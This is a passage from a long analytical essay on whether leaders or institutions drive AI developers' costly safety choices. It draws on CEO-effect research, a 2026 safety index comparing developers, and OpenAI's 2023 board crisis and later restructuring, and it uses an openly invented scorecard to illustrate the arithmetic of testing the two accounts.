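Some procedural details matter as much as these principles. Both sides should agree in advance on a list of cases, on how much the company must give up for a choice to count as a sacrifice, and on how long it must stick to that choice. Somebody with no stake in the result should score the predictions.

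### An invented scorecard

Suppose the two sides have agreed on six costly safety choices at invented developers. They will count a choice as kept if it still stands a year after the developer begins to bear its cost. A supporter of the humanist account gives each choice a 0.5 chance of being kept, and a supporter of the institutional account gives each a 0.1 chance. Both numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

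A year later the developers have kept two of the six. There are 15 possible pairs. Under the humanist account each pair has a probability of 0.5⁶, so the probability of keeping exactly two is 15/64, or about 23%. Under the institutional account each pair has a probability of 0.1² × 0.9⁴, so the probability of keeping exactly two is about 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the humanist account.

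| Choices kept, out of six | Probability if humanist account is right | Probability if institutional account is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% | 34 to 1, institutional |
| 1 | 9.4% | 35% | 3.8 to 1, institutional |
| 2 | 23% | 9.8% | 2.4 to 1, humanist |
| 3 | 31% | 1.5% | 21 to 1, humanist |

A ratio of 2.4 to 1 is weak evidence. A reader who first thought the institutional account four times as likely as the humanist one should still think it about 1.7 times as likely afterwards.

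Reclassifying a single choice can also reverse the result. Each kept choice multiplies the odds by 5 in favour of the humanist account (0.5 divided by 0.1), and each dropped choice multiplies them by 1.8 in favour of the institutional account (0.9 divided by 0.5). If the scorer moves one choice from "kept" to "dropped", the odds shift ninefold, from 2.4 to 1 for the humanist account to 3.8 to 1 against it. So if one of the two kept choices was a delay that the company needed anyway to fix a bug, the result depends on how the scorer classifies that delay.

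A forecaster who knows nothing about AI might predict as well as either account. Suppose companies in other industries have kept about 30% of comparable promises. Someone who used that rate for each of the six choices would have given a 32% probability to exactly two promises being kept, which is higher than the probability under either account. If only one is kept, the institutional account does better, but its probability for that result is only 1.2 times the forecaster's.

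Supporters of the humanist account would do better to give up its flat 0.5. They believe that leaders' convictions matter, so they should be able to say *which* choices will last. Suppose they give 0.8 to two choices that leaders have defended in public for years and 0.2 to the other four. If exactly those two survive, the humanist forecast beats the flat 0.3 by about 12 to 1. If two of the other four survive instead, it loses by about 21 to 1. This would test the humanist account much better than counting how many choices companies keep, because the result would depend on whether choices last when leaders believe in them.

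Bolder forecasts risk larger losses. Someone who took Ruthenis's model almost literally and gave each choice a 0.01 chance would lose to the 0.5 forecast by about 160 to 1 if companies kept two of six. If companies kept none, they would win by 60 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 for the milder version.

### Why real evidence would be weaker

The calculation treats the six choices as independent, but choices at one company are linked because the same chief executive makes them, under the same directors and with the same bank balance. If the two kept choices both came from one decision in one week, it would be more accurate to count them as one. That leaves one kept choice out of five, and the evidence then favours the institutional account by 2.1 to 1. If instead the four dropped choices were promises in a single document that the company rewrote once, those four count as one. That leaves two kept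 choices out of three, and the evidence favours the humanist account by about 14 to 1.

Secrecy does even more damage because it is selective. A company that makes a sacrifice for safety usually wants people to know, whereas a manager who shortens a test has no reason to mention it. Suppose developers faced 20 costly choices and kept their safety commitments in two. If outsiders hear about those two but only four of the other 18, they will see two commitments kept out of six and conclude that the evidence slightly favours the humanist account, while the full record would favour the institutional account by roughly 1,600 to 1. There may be some bias in the other direction, since journalists like to report broken promises and seldom write about safeguards that are still in place. Agreeing on a list of cases beforehand helps with both biases, but only for choices that outsiders know are coming.

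People who choose their cases after the event can reach the wrong conclusion even when all the facts are public. A humanist remembers the delays and a sceptic remembers the abandoned pledges, and each can compile an accurate list that supports what they already believed.

The small number of cases matters less if the accounts' predictions are far apart. If the predicted chances are 0.5 and 0.1, and the events are independent, it takes about six to eight cases on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one account. But if the humanist lowers 0.5 to 0.3, which is probably closer to what many humanists believe, it takes about 20 to 26. The industry might need many years to produce that many independent and undisputed cases, and by then the companies would have changed so much that the early cases might no longer be relevant.

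It is also hard to judge which decisions were "costly". A five-week delay may have lost a developer a large contract, or it may have made no difference because the computers weren't ready. Often the company itself won't know. A threshold set in advance, such as a month's delay to a finished model or 5% of a year's revenue, will misclassify some cases, but whoever sets it won't know which account the errors will favor.

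### Simple rules and expert judgement

People who know a developer well have reason to doubt that they can predict its decisions better than a scorecard can. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as which parolees would reoffend or how trainees would perform. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

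Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts see such exceptions too often. An insider who hears that a test result visibly shook the chief executive may think this overrides the company's long record of releasing on time. The insider will sometimes be right, but to find out how often, somebody would have to write down the insider's exceptions and check them.

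The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules such as predicting that recent trends will continue. Experts who explained most things by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that apply a single account to every decision at every developer. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some amateurs did very well, often by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the details of the case.

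Nobody has hundreds of past safety decisions to fit a formula's weights to. But another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas giving each relevant factor the same weight can also predict better than experts. An outsider could score each coming decision on the company's months of cash, its lead over its nearest rival, and whether its chief executive has publicly promised to wait, and see how well the total predicts delays.

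Simple rules don't inherently favour the institutional account, because a leader's beliefs can be one of the factors. The outsider can therefore also compare the accounts by removing everything about the leader and checking whether the forecasts get worse. If they don't, the leader's beliefs weren't adding anything, at least for prediction.

### Predicting a company and changing it

A regulator choosing which developers to inspect, or a researcher choosing an employer, mainly needs good forecasts, and a false account can still provide them. The economist Milton Friedman defended theories of this kind in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He wrote that an expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the complicated mathematics of how the balls will travel, and that a theory that assumes he knows it will predict his shots. Ruthenis's account of managers making concessions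 that give up little is also an "as if" theory.

Someone who wants to change the company needs more than accurate predictions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle in place won't stop the storm. Hayek had a similar worry about economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that theories about aggregates such as the unemployment rate can mislead people into believing they can manipulate those aggregates directly, when each one only describes the net effect of millions of separate decisions.

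Suppose a forecaster has correctly predicted five times in a row that the invented company would release a model over its testers' objections. The forecasts could be right because testers who object keep leaving, because the release rule puts the burden of proof on testers, or because customer contracts penalize late delivery. A reformer would respond to the first with better protection for testers, to the second with a new rule, and to the third with different contracts. The forecaster's record doesn't help her choose among these, and if she picks the wrong one, the sixth release will go ahead as forecast.

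A pattern can also break down once somebody tries to use it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adjust to new government policies, so relationships that held under the old ones may fail. Suppose developers with an independent safety board keep more of their promises, and lawmakers therefore require every developer to have one. If the boards were associated with good behaviour only because careful founders liked to set them up, less careful founders would appoint their friends, and developers' behaviour would improve little.

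So an account that predicts slightly worse but gets the mechanism right can be more useful to a reformer than one that predicts better. For example, the invented company might never have had a chief executive who cared about delays. A forecaster who ignored chief executives would then have a perfect record but would not know what a different chief executive could do. To find out, a reformer would have to look at companies where the leader changed, preferably while little else did.

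Predictions can also affect the people they are about. If staff come to believe that their company drops every expensive safeguard, the ones who care most may leave or stop objecting, which would make the belief more accurate. A chief executive who reads that she is bound to give in may keep her promise, partly out of irritation. Forecasters who mainly want a clean test could leave their predictions sealed with a third party until the predicted date has passed, while those who want to influence the company would do better to publish them.

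## How much leaders matter: evidence from companies and from AI developers

Thousands of ordinary companies have changed leaders while staying in the same business. Researchers have used those changes to estimate the leader effect, the share of the differences in companies' results or conduct that is due to who leads them. The leading AI developers have rarely changed leaders, so research on ordinary companies is the best available guide to how large the effect might be there.

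In 1972, the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first well-known estimate of how much leaders affect company performance, using the records of 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965. They attributed 14.5% of the variation in return on sales (profit as a share of sales) to leaders, according to Hambrick and Quigley's *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (2014). The later American estimates listed in that paper range from 8.7% to 31.6%. Many scholars took the 1972 figure as evidence that circumstances leave leaders little influence, but Thomas (1988) argued that it and the studies that followed had shown the opposite.

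How much leaders matter also depends on the industry. Lieberson and O'Connor found that leaders had a much larger effect in soap and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and a larger one in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. If that still holds, the heads of AI developers should matter more than most company heads, because AI is growing fast.

### How researchers divide the variation

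Researchers measure how much annual profits vary across companies and years. They first calculate how much of that variation the year alone explains, since profits fall nearly everywhere in a recession. Then they add the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. The leader effect is the additional variation explained by adding the chief executive.

The order in which companies and chief executives are added to the analysis matters a great deal because their effects overlap. If one person ran a profitable company for most of the period, either the person or the company could deserve the credit. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) attributed 18.0% of the variation to chief executives when they were added last and 52.8% when they were added first. The usual order puts chief executives last, which favours the institutional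 account because the company gets all the shared credit.

Hambrick and Quigley object that the usual method also uses the wrong comparison, because it measures each chief executive against the company's average instead of against her predecessor. Suppose a company scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under its second and 12 under its third. The average is 9, so the usual method attributes a gain of only 1 to the second, while Hambrick and Quigley's attributes 5. Their method produces much larger estimates of leader effects, 38.5% for return on assets. It adjusts for the company's health when a chief executive arrives, but it can still attribute to her improvements that her predecessor started.

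### Luck that looks like leadership

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) replaced real profits with random numbers and left the companies, years and chief executives as they were. Chief executives could not have affected the random numbers, but the standard calculation still attributed 13.3% of the variation in them to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for real profits.

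A chief executive who serves for five years has five random results, and their average is almost never exactly the company's average. The calculation attributes the difference to her. Short tenures make the error worse because good and bad luck have fewer years to cancel out.

The size of the error is easy to predict. Quigley and Graffin had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. If profits were purely random, each category added to the calculation would account for about one 20,348th of the variation by chance. The first chief executive at each company doesn't count as an added category, because the company is already in the calculation, so subtracting 1,399 from 3,627 leaves 2,228. Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives about 11%, which matches the 11.0% Quigley and Graffin found when they repeated Fitza's test.

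A standard correction that penalizes the calculation for each category it adds reduced the leader effect to 13.0% with real profits and to zero with random ones. Multilevel modelling, which accounts for how chief executives are grouped within companies, gave 21.8% and 0.1%.

In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leaders is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. His original random numbers were independent from year to year, but real luck can last. Neither correction can distinguish a lucky contract that pays for five years from five years of good management.

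This problem is more serious for profits than for safety decisions. A chief executive can lose money through bad luck, whereas hiring an outside evaluator is a deliberate choice. The problem also affects counts of accidents and scandals, because a careless developer may go years without either.

Observers make a similar mistake when they judge leaders without statistics. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich described it in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985). In their experiments, people gave a company's leader more of the credit or blame when its results were very good or very bad. Observers are likely to do the same with AI developers, because these companies have enormous valuations and famous founders.

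Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, asked whether Americans' growing fascination with chief executives had some basis in fact. Their data covered 1,015 companies and 2,732 chief executives over 60 years:

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's share of variation in return on sales | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Industry's share | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
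| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Some of this rise may be the error that Fitza identified, because the later periods had much more unexplained variation that could be wrongly credited to CEOs. But the multilevel estimate also rose, from 8.6% to 26.4%, and that method produces almost no CEO effect from random numbers. *Do CEOs matter in the long run?* attributes the American increase partly to stronger competition. If that is right, it is a problem for the competitive-pressure account, which implies that tougher competition leaves leaders with less influence.

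### Leaders who moved, died or fell ill

An executive who takes the same habits to a second company is better evidence that leaders matter than one who stays at one company. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers across about 600 American companies, including only those who spent at least three years in each job. They first accounted for what the company, the year and circumstances such as cash flow could explain, then added the managers' identities to see how much more these explained.

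The gain depended on the decision. The share of variation the economists could account for rose from 25% to 36% for acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for borrowing. It rose from 46% to 83% for overheads as a share of sales, which they used as a measure of cost-cutting. Heads of divisions and chief operating officers, rather than chief executives, accounted for most of the gain on acquisitions. A search for the people who matter at an AI developer should therefore include whoever runs research or safety testing.

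Managers may also bring their appetite for risk from one company to the next. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) used the same approach in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* and found that who manages a company helps explain how exposed it is to market-wide movements.

Bertrand and Schoar warn that they did not measure the causal effect of managers. A board that has already decided to buy rival companies may hire a manager who likes making acquisitions. The manager's style would then predict the acquisitions well, even though the board decided on them before hiring the manager.

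Deaths avoid part of this problem because boards don't choose when they happen. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. Jones and Olken found the strongest effect in autocracies, where fewer people could restrain the leader, and no clear effect in democracies.

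*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish hospital records and found that companies' profits and investment suffered while their chief executive was ill, but not in the same way when other senior managers were. The board's choice of leader can't explain this result, because the same person ran the company before and after the illness. The finding is good evidence that companies need their chief executives, but weaker evidence that a different chief executive would make different decisions, since a company whose chief executive is absent may just decide things more slowly.

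### Conduct instead of profit

Safety decisions are closer to a company's treatment of its workers or the environment than to its profits. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, estimated the leader effect on social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires. They used the ratings of an investment research firm, KLD, and several methods:

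| How they measured the leader's share | Leader effect |
|---|---|
| Each leader compared with what she inherited | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | 22.3% |
| Leaders who moved between companies, plus the other leaders of those companies | 15.3% |
| Each leader compared with the company's average | 12.7% |
| Only leaders who moved, and only what they carried with them | 6.8% |

The largest figure is more than four times the smallest, although the ratings come from the same source. The smallest is based only on 48 chief executives who ran two or more companies, so it excludes what all the others did. It also excludes anything a leader does at one company but not at the next. For example, a chief executive who is cautious at a rich company and careless at a poor one affects both, but the figure excludes her effect because her style isn't consistent.

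Wernicke and colleagues also looked at 359 leadership changes that followed a death, an illness or a normal retirement, and the leader effect was still 26.9%. This makes it unlikely that companies were mostly replacing their leaders as part of a new policy. It doesn't rule out the board's influence, because the board still picks the successor.

Leaders had a somewhat smaller effect on irresponsible conduct than on responsible conduct, while the industry had a larger one. So the head of an AI developer might find it easier to add a safety programme than to stop a harmful practice that every rival company follows. Leaders also mattered more at companies with plenty of spare cash (32.9%) than at those with little (27.0%). The competitive-pressure account predicts a difference in that direction, but probably a much bigger one.

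An effect of 29.8% is quite large for a forecaster. The year, the industry and the company's earlier record together account for 41.8% of the variation in KLD's ratings, and adding the chief executive's identity would cut the typical remaining error by about 30%. But that improvement is calculated in hindsight, because researchers estimate each chief executive's tendency from the same years they then explain. Someone predicting what a *new* leader will do has only her record elsewhere, and for that purpose 6.8% may be a better estimate.

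### Comparing the AI developers

The fullest comparison of AI developers' conduct is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 practices and graded nine developers on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the caution that followed it.

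| Developer | Who controls it | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders hold most of the general votes; a trust elects most directors | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
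| xAI | Elon Musk | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | D | F | 0.47 |

The differences are large, and they match some of the companies' written policies. Anthropic has a detailed safety framework and has committed to outside audits. xAI has published danger thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure for how crossing one would affect the decision to release a model. DeepSeek has not published a framework.

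Each of the six developers in the table had the same person in charge throughout the period, except for a few days in 2023 when OpenAI lost Altman. No calculation can therefore separate the leader's effect from the company's, and the table can't be used to rank Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis (who runs Google DeepMind), Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang. Quigley and Graffin dropped every company with only one chief executive from their sample for this reason, and would have had to drop all six developers.

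Country is easier to separate, at least roughly. The other three developers in the Index are Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, and the French company Mistral. Country accounts for 53% of the variation in all nine scores. With only nine companies, random scores would give 25% on average, and the correction that Quigley and Graffin used lowers the 53% to 38%. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 under different leaders and owners, and the Future of Life Institute attributes both ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

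Nearly all the variation not explained by country is among the five American companies. They face the same national government and compete for many of the same researchers, so differences in leadership could explain the gaps between them, but so could several other factors.

Google DeepMind and Meta have the most similar ownership. Advertising funds both, and one or two founders can outvote the other shareholders of each parent company. Yet Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher, which neither ownership nor a shortage of money explains well. A difference in outlook might explain it, since DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company, while Meta built its reputation in AI by giving away model weights. But giving away weights is also a difference in business model, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

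The business model probably matters a good deal for the lowest scores. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that models behave very differently when they act as agents, and that open-weight models do worst. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights. But xAI sells access to its leading models much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and its score was still less than a third of either company's.

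Musk is the most obvious explanation for xAI's score, but not the only one. xAI started years after OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that are behind in a race have more reason to cut corners. Its grade also fell from D to F in half a year under the same leader. Some of that fall may reflect what xAI disclosed rather than what it did. Its grade for sharing information fell from a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D, and for the first time since the earliest edition, xAI didn't return the institute's survey.

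Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth, although Zuckerberg's control hadn't changed. On the humanist account, the rise could be due to Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had put in charge of its AI work in mid-2025. Bertrand and Schoar's results on heads of divisions make this plausible. But Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks that spring, as American and European legal deadlines approached. The leaders of five companies are unlikely to have been persuaded separately in the same few months.

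Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also loosened their commitments together. All four weakened or withdrew pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, and between 2024 and 2026 they all dropped earlier bans on military use. The humanist account has trouble explaining this pattern, because the companies' leaders had expressed quite different views about risk. It is better at explaining differences between companies than changes over time. Anthropic, for example, stayed ahead of Meta on safety while both moved in the same direction.

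### Do leaders' beliefs predict the grades?

On the humanist account, leaders who worry about the danger from advanced AI should run safer companies. Amodei and Hassabis fit this prediction. Mistral's leaders also fit it, since they play down the danger and sometimes dismiss it, and their company came last.

Musk doesn't fit this pattern. He has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, yet his company, xAI, got the same grade as Mistral. He may think the world will be safer if he develops powerful AI first, but a forecaster who knew only that he was worried would have badly misjudged xAI. The Future of Life Institute also found that public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

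*Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theory that might predict companies' decisions better than their leaders' stated beliefs do. Managers have limited attention, and in complex environments they focus it on what they already understand best, so small differences in expertise can produce large differences in what companies do. A chief executive who has run safety experiments may ask about an odd test result that another would skip, even if both say safety is their priority. The prediction is at least testable, since leaders' careers are public.

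The Index's scoring makes the link between leaders' beliefs and their companies' conduct look slightly stronger than it is. One of its 37 indicators is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a worried leader who speaks about them raises the company's score without changing its practices. The experts also know which company they are grading, and no formula sets how much weight they give each practice, so the romance of leadership may affect their grades as it does anyone else's judgment.

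### One reckless developer

Even if the average leader makes little difference, an extreme one could matter a great deal. Someone who controls a developer alone can act on an unusual judgement that a board or committee would have moderated. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that share returns varied more among companies whose chief executives held more power. Jones and Olken's result about autocrats supports the same conclusion.

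Wider differences in developers' conduct don't necessarily increase the overall danger. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, which makes the combined risk about 4.9%. If individual control changed those chances to 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the combined risk would still be about 4.9%.

Recklessness may change the risk more than care does, though. A developer that starts at a 1% risk can remove at most one percentage point by being careful, but it can add far more by being careless. Suppose the five developers range from two steps more careful to two steps less careful, and each step halves or doubles the risk. Their risks are then 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. The combined risk rises to about 7.6%, and the most reckless company accounts for about half of it. A company can also speed up the whole field by releasing a powerful model, but it can't make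 the others pause by stopping its own work.

This is a good argument for spreading control when several developers could each cause a disaster. It is much weaker if ordinary corporate behaviour is already very dangerous. Suppose one developer is so far ahead that only its conduct matters, and a committee running it would follow industry custom and accept a 60% risk of disaster. A single owner who is equally likely to accept a 20% risk or a 90% risk would lower the average risk to 55%. People who expect ordinary corporate behaviour to end badly may reasonably prefer to take a chance on an unusual owner.

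The Index offers little support for gambling on individual control. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which are each controlled by one person, all scored well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pattern also holds within China, where DeepSeek scored about half as much as Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. If individual control only made companies vary more, some of these companies should have been unusually careful. Perhaps people who insist on keeping control of an AI company tend to be risk-takers, or unusually confident that things will turn out well.

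Three companies are too few to establish that, and the result depends on how one defines control. Founders can outvote the other shareholders at Alphabet and, on general matters, at Anthropic. If the group is defined by founder control, it includes the best developer in the Index and some of the worst, which is consistent with a wider range.

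## Boards and trusts designed to put safety first

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't want investors, or any single person, to control powerful AI. Both groups therefore gave power over who runs the company to a body meant to have no stake in its profits. If such a body has stopped its company from doing something profitable, and the decision lasted, people can deliberately build an institution that changes what a developer does. If insiders or investors get around the rules when following them would reduce profits, the emergent-institution account predicts the outcome better.

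### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a simple majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and Altman had helped design the structure that way, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the company but had no seat on the board.

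Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI (Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Much of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders.

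Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Removing him hadn't been feasible until several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the three outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of lying consistently and setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

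On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In their public statement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

On Saturday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff. He testified that he couldn't get a clear answer from the directors about why they had acted, and called the affair "amateur city", according to California Insider. He was afraid the staff would leave in large numbers, which would hurt both Microsoft and OpenAI.

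That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the other directors were much more favourable. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it, and so did Murati, although most of the screenshots in his memo had come from her.

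Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

### What the directors were worried about

The evidence that the dismissal was a fight over safety is mixed, though people often remember it that way. Toner testified at the trial in 2026 that there was no single cause. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley's reasons were similar, and she said the directors had come to doubt that they could trust what Altman told them.

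A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that the old board hadn't removed Altman out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's summary of the findings. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

Honesty and safety are hard to separate here, though. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors" and said this could work only if managers kept the board informed. Directors need reliable information about a new model to judge whether to release it. McCauley also worried that the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

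The directors' evidence had gaps. Sutskever's memo discussed whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month, had needed to go before the company's safety review board. Under questioning, he said he didn't know whether it had. He had relied on Murati's account and hadn't spoken to the others involved because it hadn't occurred to him. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

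### Did the people or the money decide it?

On one reading, a handful of people came close to changing the course of the leading AI company. If Sutskever had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. If Anthropic hadn't seen practical obstacles, Amodei might have ended up running both companies. The dismissal might have lasted if the directors had checked the memo, found a successor who would stand by their decision, and told the staff what Altman had done. Sutskever also seriously misjudged the employees, though he worked with them every day. He hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

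On the other reading, the reversal was close to inevitable. Employees were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Microsoft had the money and the computers to hire all of them. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for its choice, and it gave way within five days.

Money alone probably doesn't explain the letter. Some employees liked Altman, and many must have been angry at losing him without an explanation. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he hadn't been worried about his shares that weekend. He has since estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had a lot to lose even if he wasn't thinking about it. Loyalty, anger and money were all reasons to sign,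 so the letter doesn't show how many employees would have signed for any one of them alone.

The directors could also have let the company collapse. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission, Toner answered, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed at the time. Her answer makes sense for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to keep a company alive. But the same researchers would then have built much the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule anyone.

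The best argument for the institutional reading is that even wiser directors would have needed a large part of the staff on their side before they acted. Better preparation would have improved their chances, perhaps by a lot, but it would not have removed that need. An observer who knew only the charter would have expected the dismissal to last, but knowing who owned shares and who could offer the staff jobs would have given them good reason to doubt it. Even with that knowledge, the dismissal itself would have been hard to predict, because it depended on one man's changing opinion of his boss.

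The episode also changed the board. The staff and Microsoft had in effect replaced directors, although legally only directors could do so. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the money its plans required.

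The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan in court because a charity's assets have to serve its stated purpose. Former employees, academics and campaigners urged them to. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and it completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, and Microsoft got about 27%.

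The attorneys general attached conditions. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that can halt releases, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a board member. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, weren't on the company's board.

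All but two of the foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both boards, so the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the foundation was only nominally in charge and had hired its first employees a month before the trial. Molo was arguing for his client, but directors without staff do have to rely on the company for nearly all their information.

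Musk's side and OpenAI also dispute what the nonprofit gave away. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that it had surrendered significant value twice, to Microsoft in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he relied on facts Molo had asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said it could have had more. The nonprofit's wealth doesn't determine whether it puts safety first, since a very rich foundation can still approve every release.

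The trial settled none of this, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. He plans to appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

The restructuring is better evidence for the humanist account than the 2023 crisis is. OpenAI wanted to drop an expensive constraint, people objected, and the constraint survived in a weaker form. But it survived because two attorneys general could go to court, and OpenAI couldn't hire them away or pressure them with threats of resignation. The founders' choice to start OpenAI as a charity still mattered, because it gave the attorneys general that power.

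The same officials could also relax the terms. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to request this if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. The foundation's record of decisions against the company's commercial interest consists mainly of the two delays that Kolter testified about. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted or what they cost.

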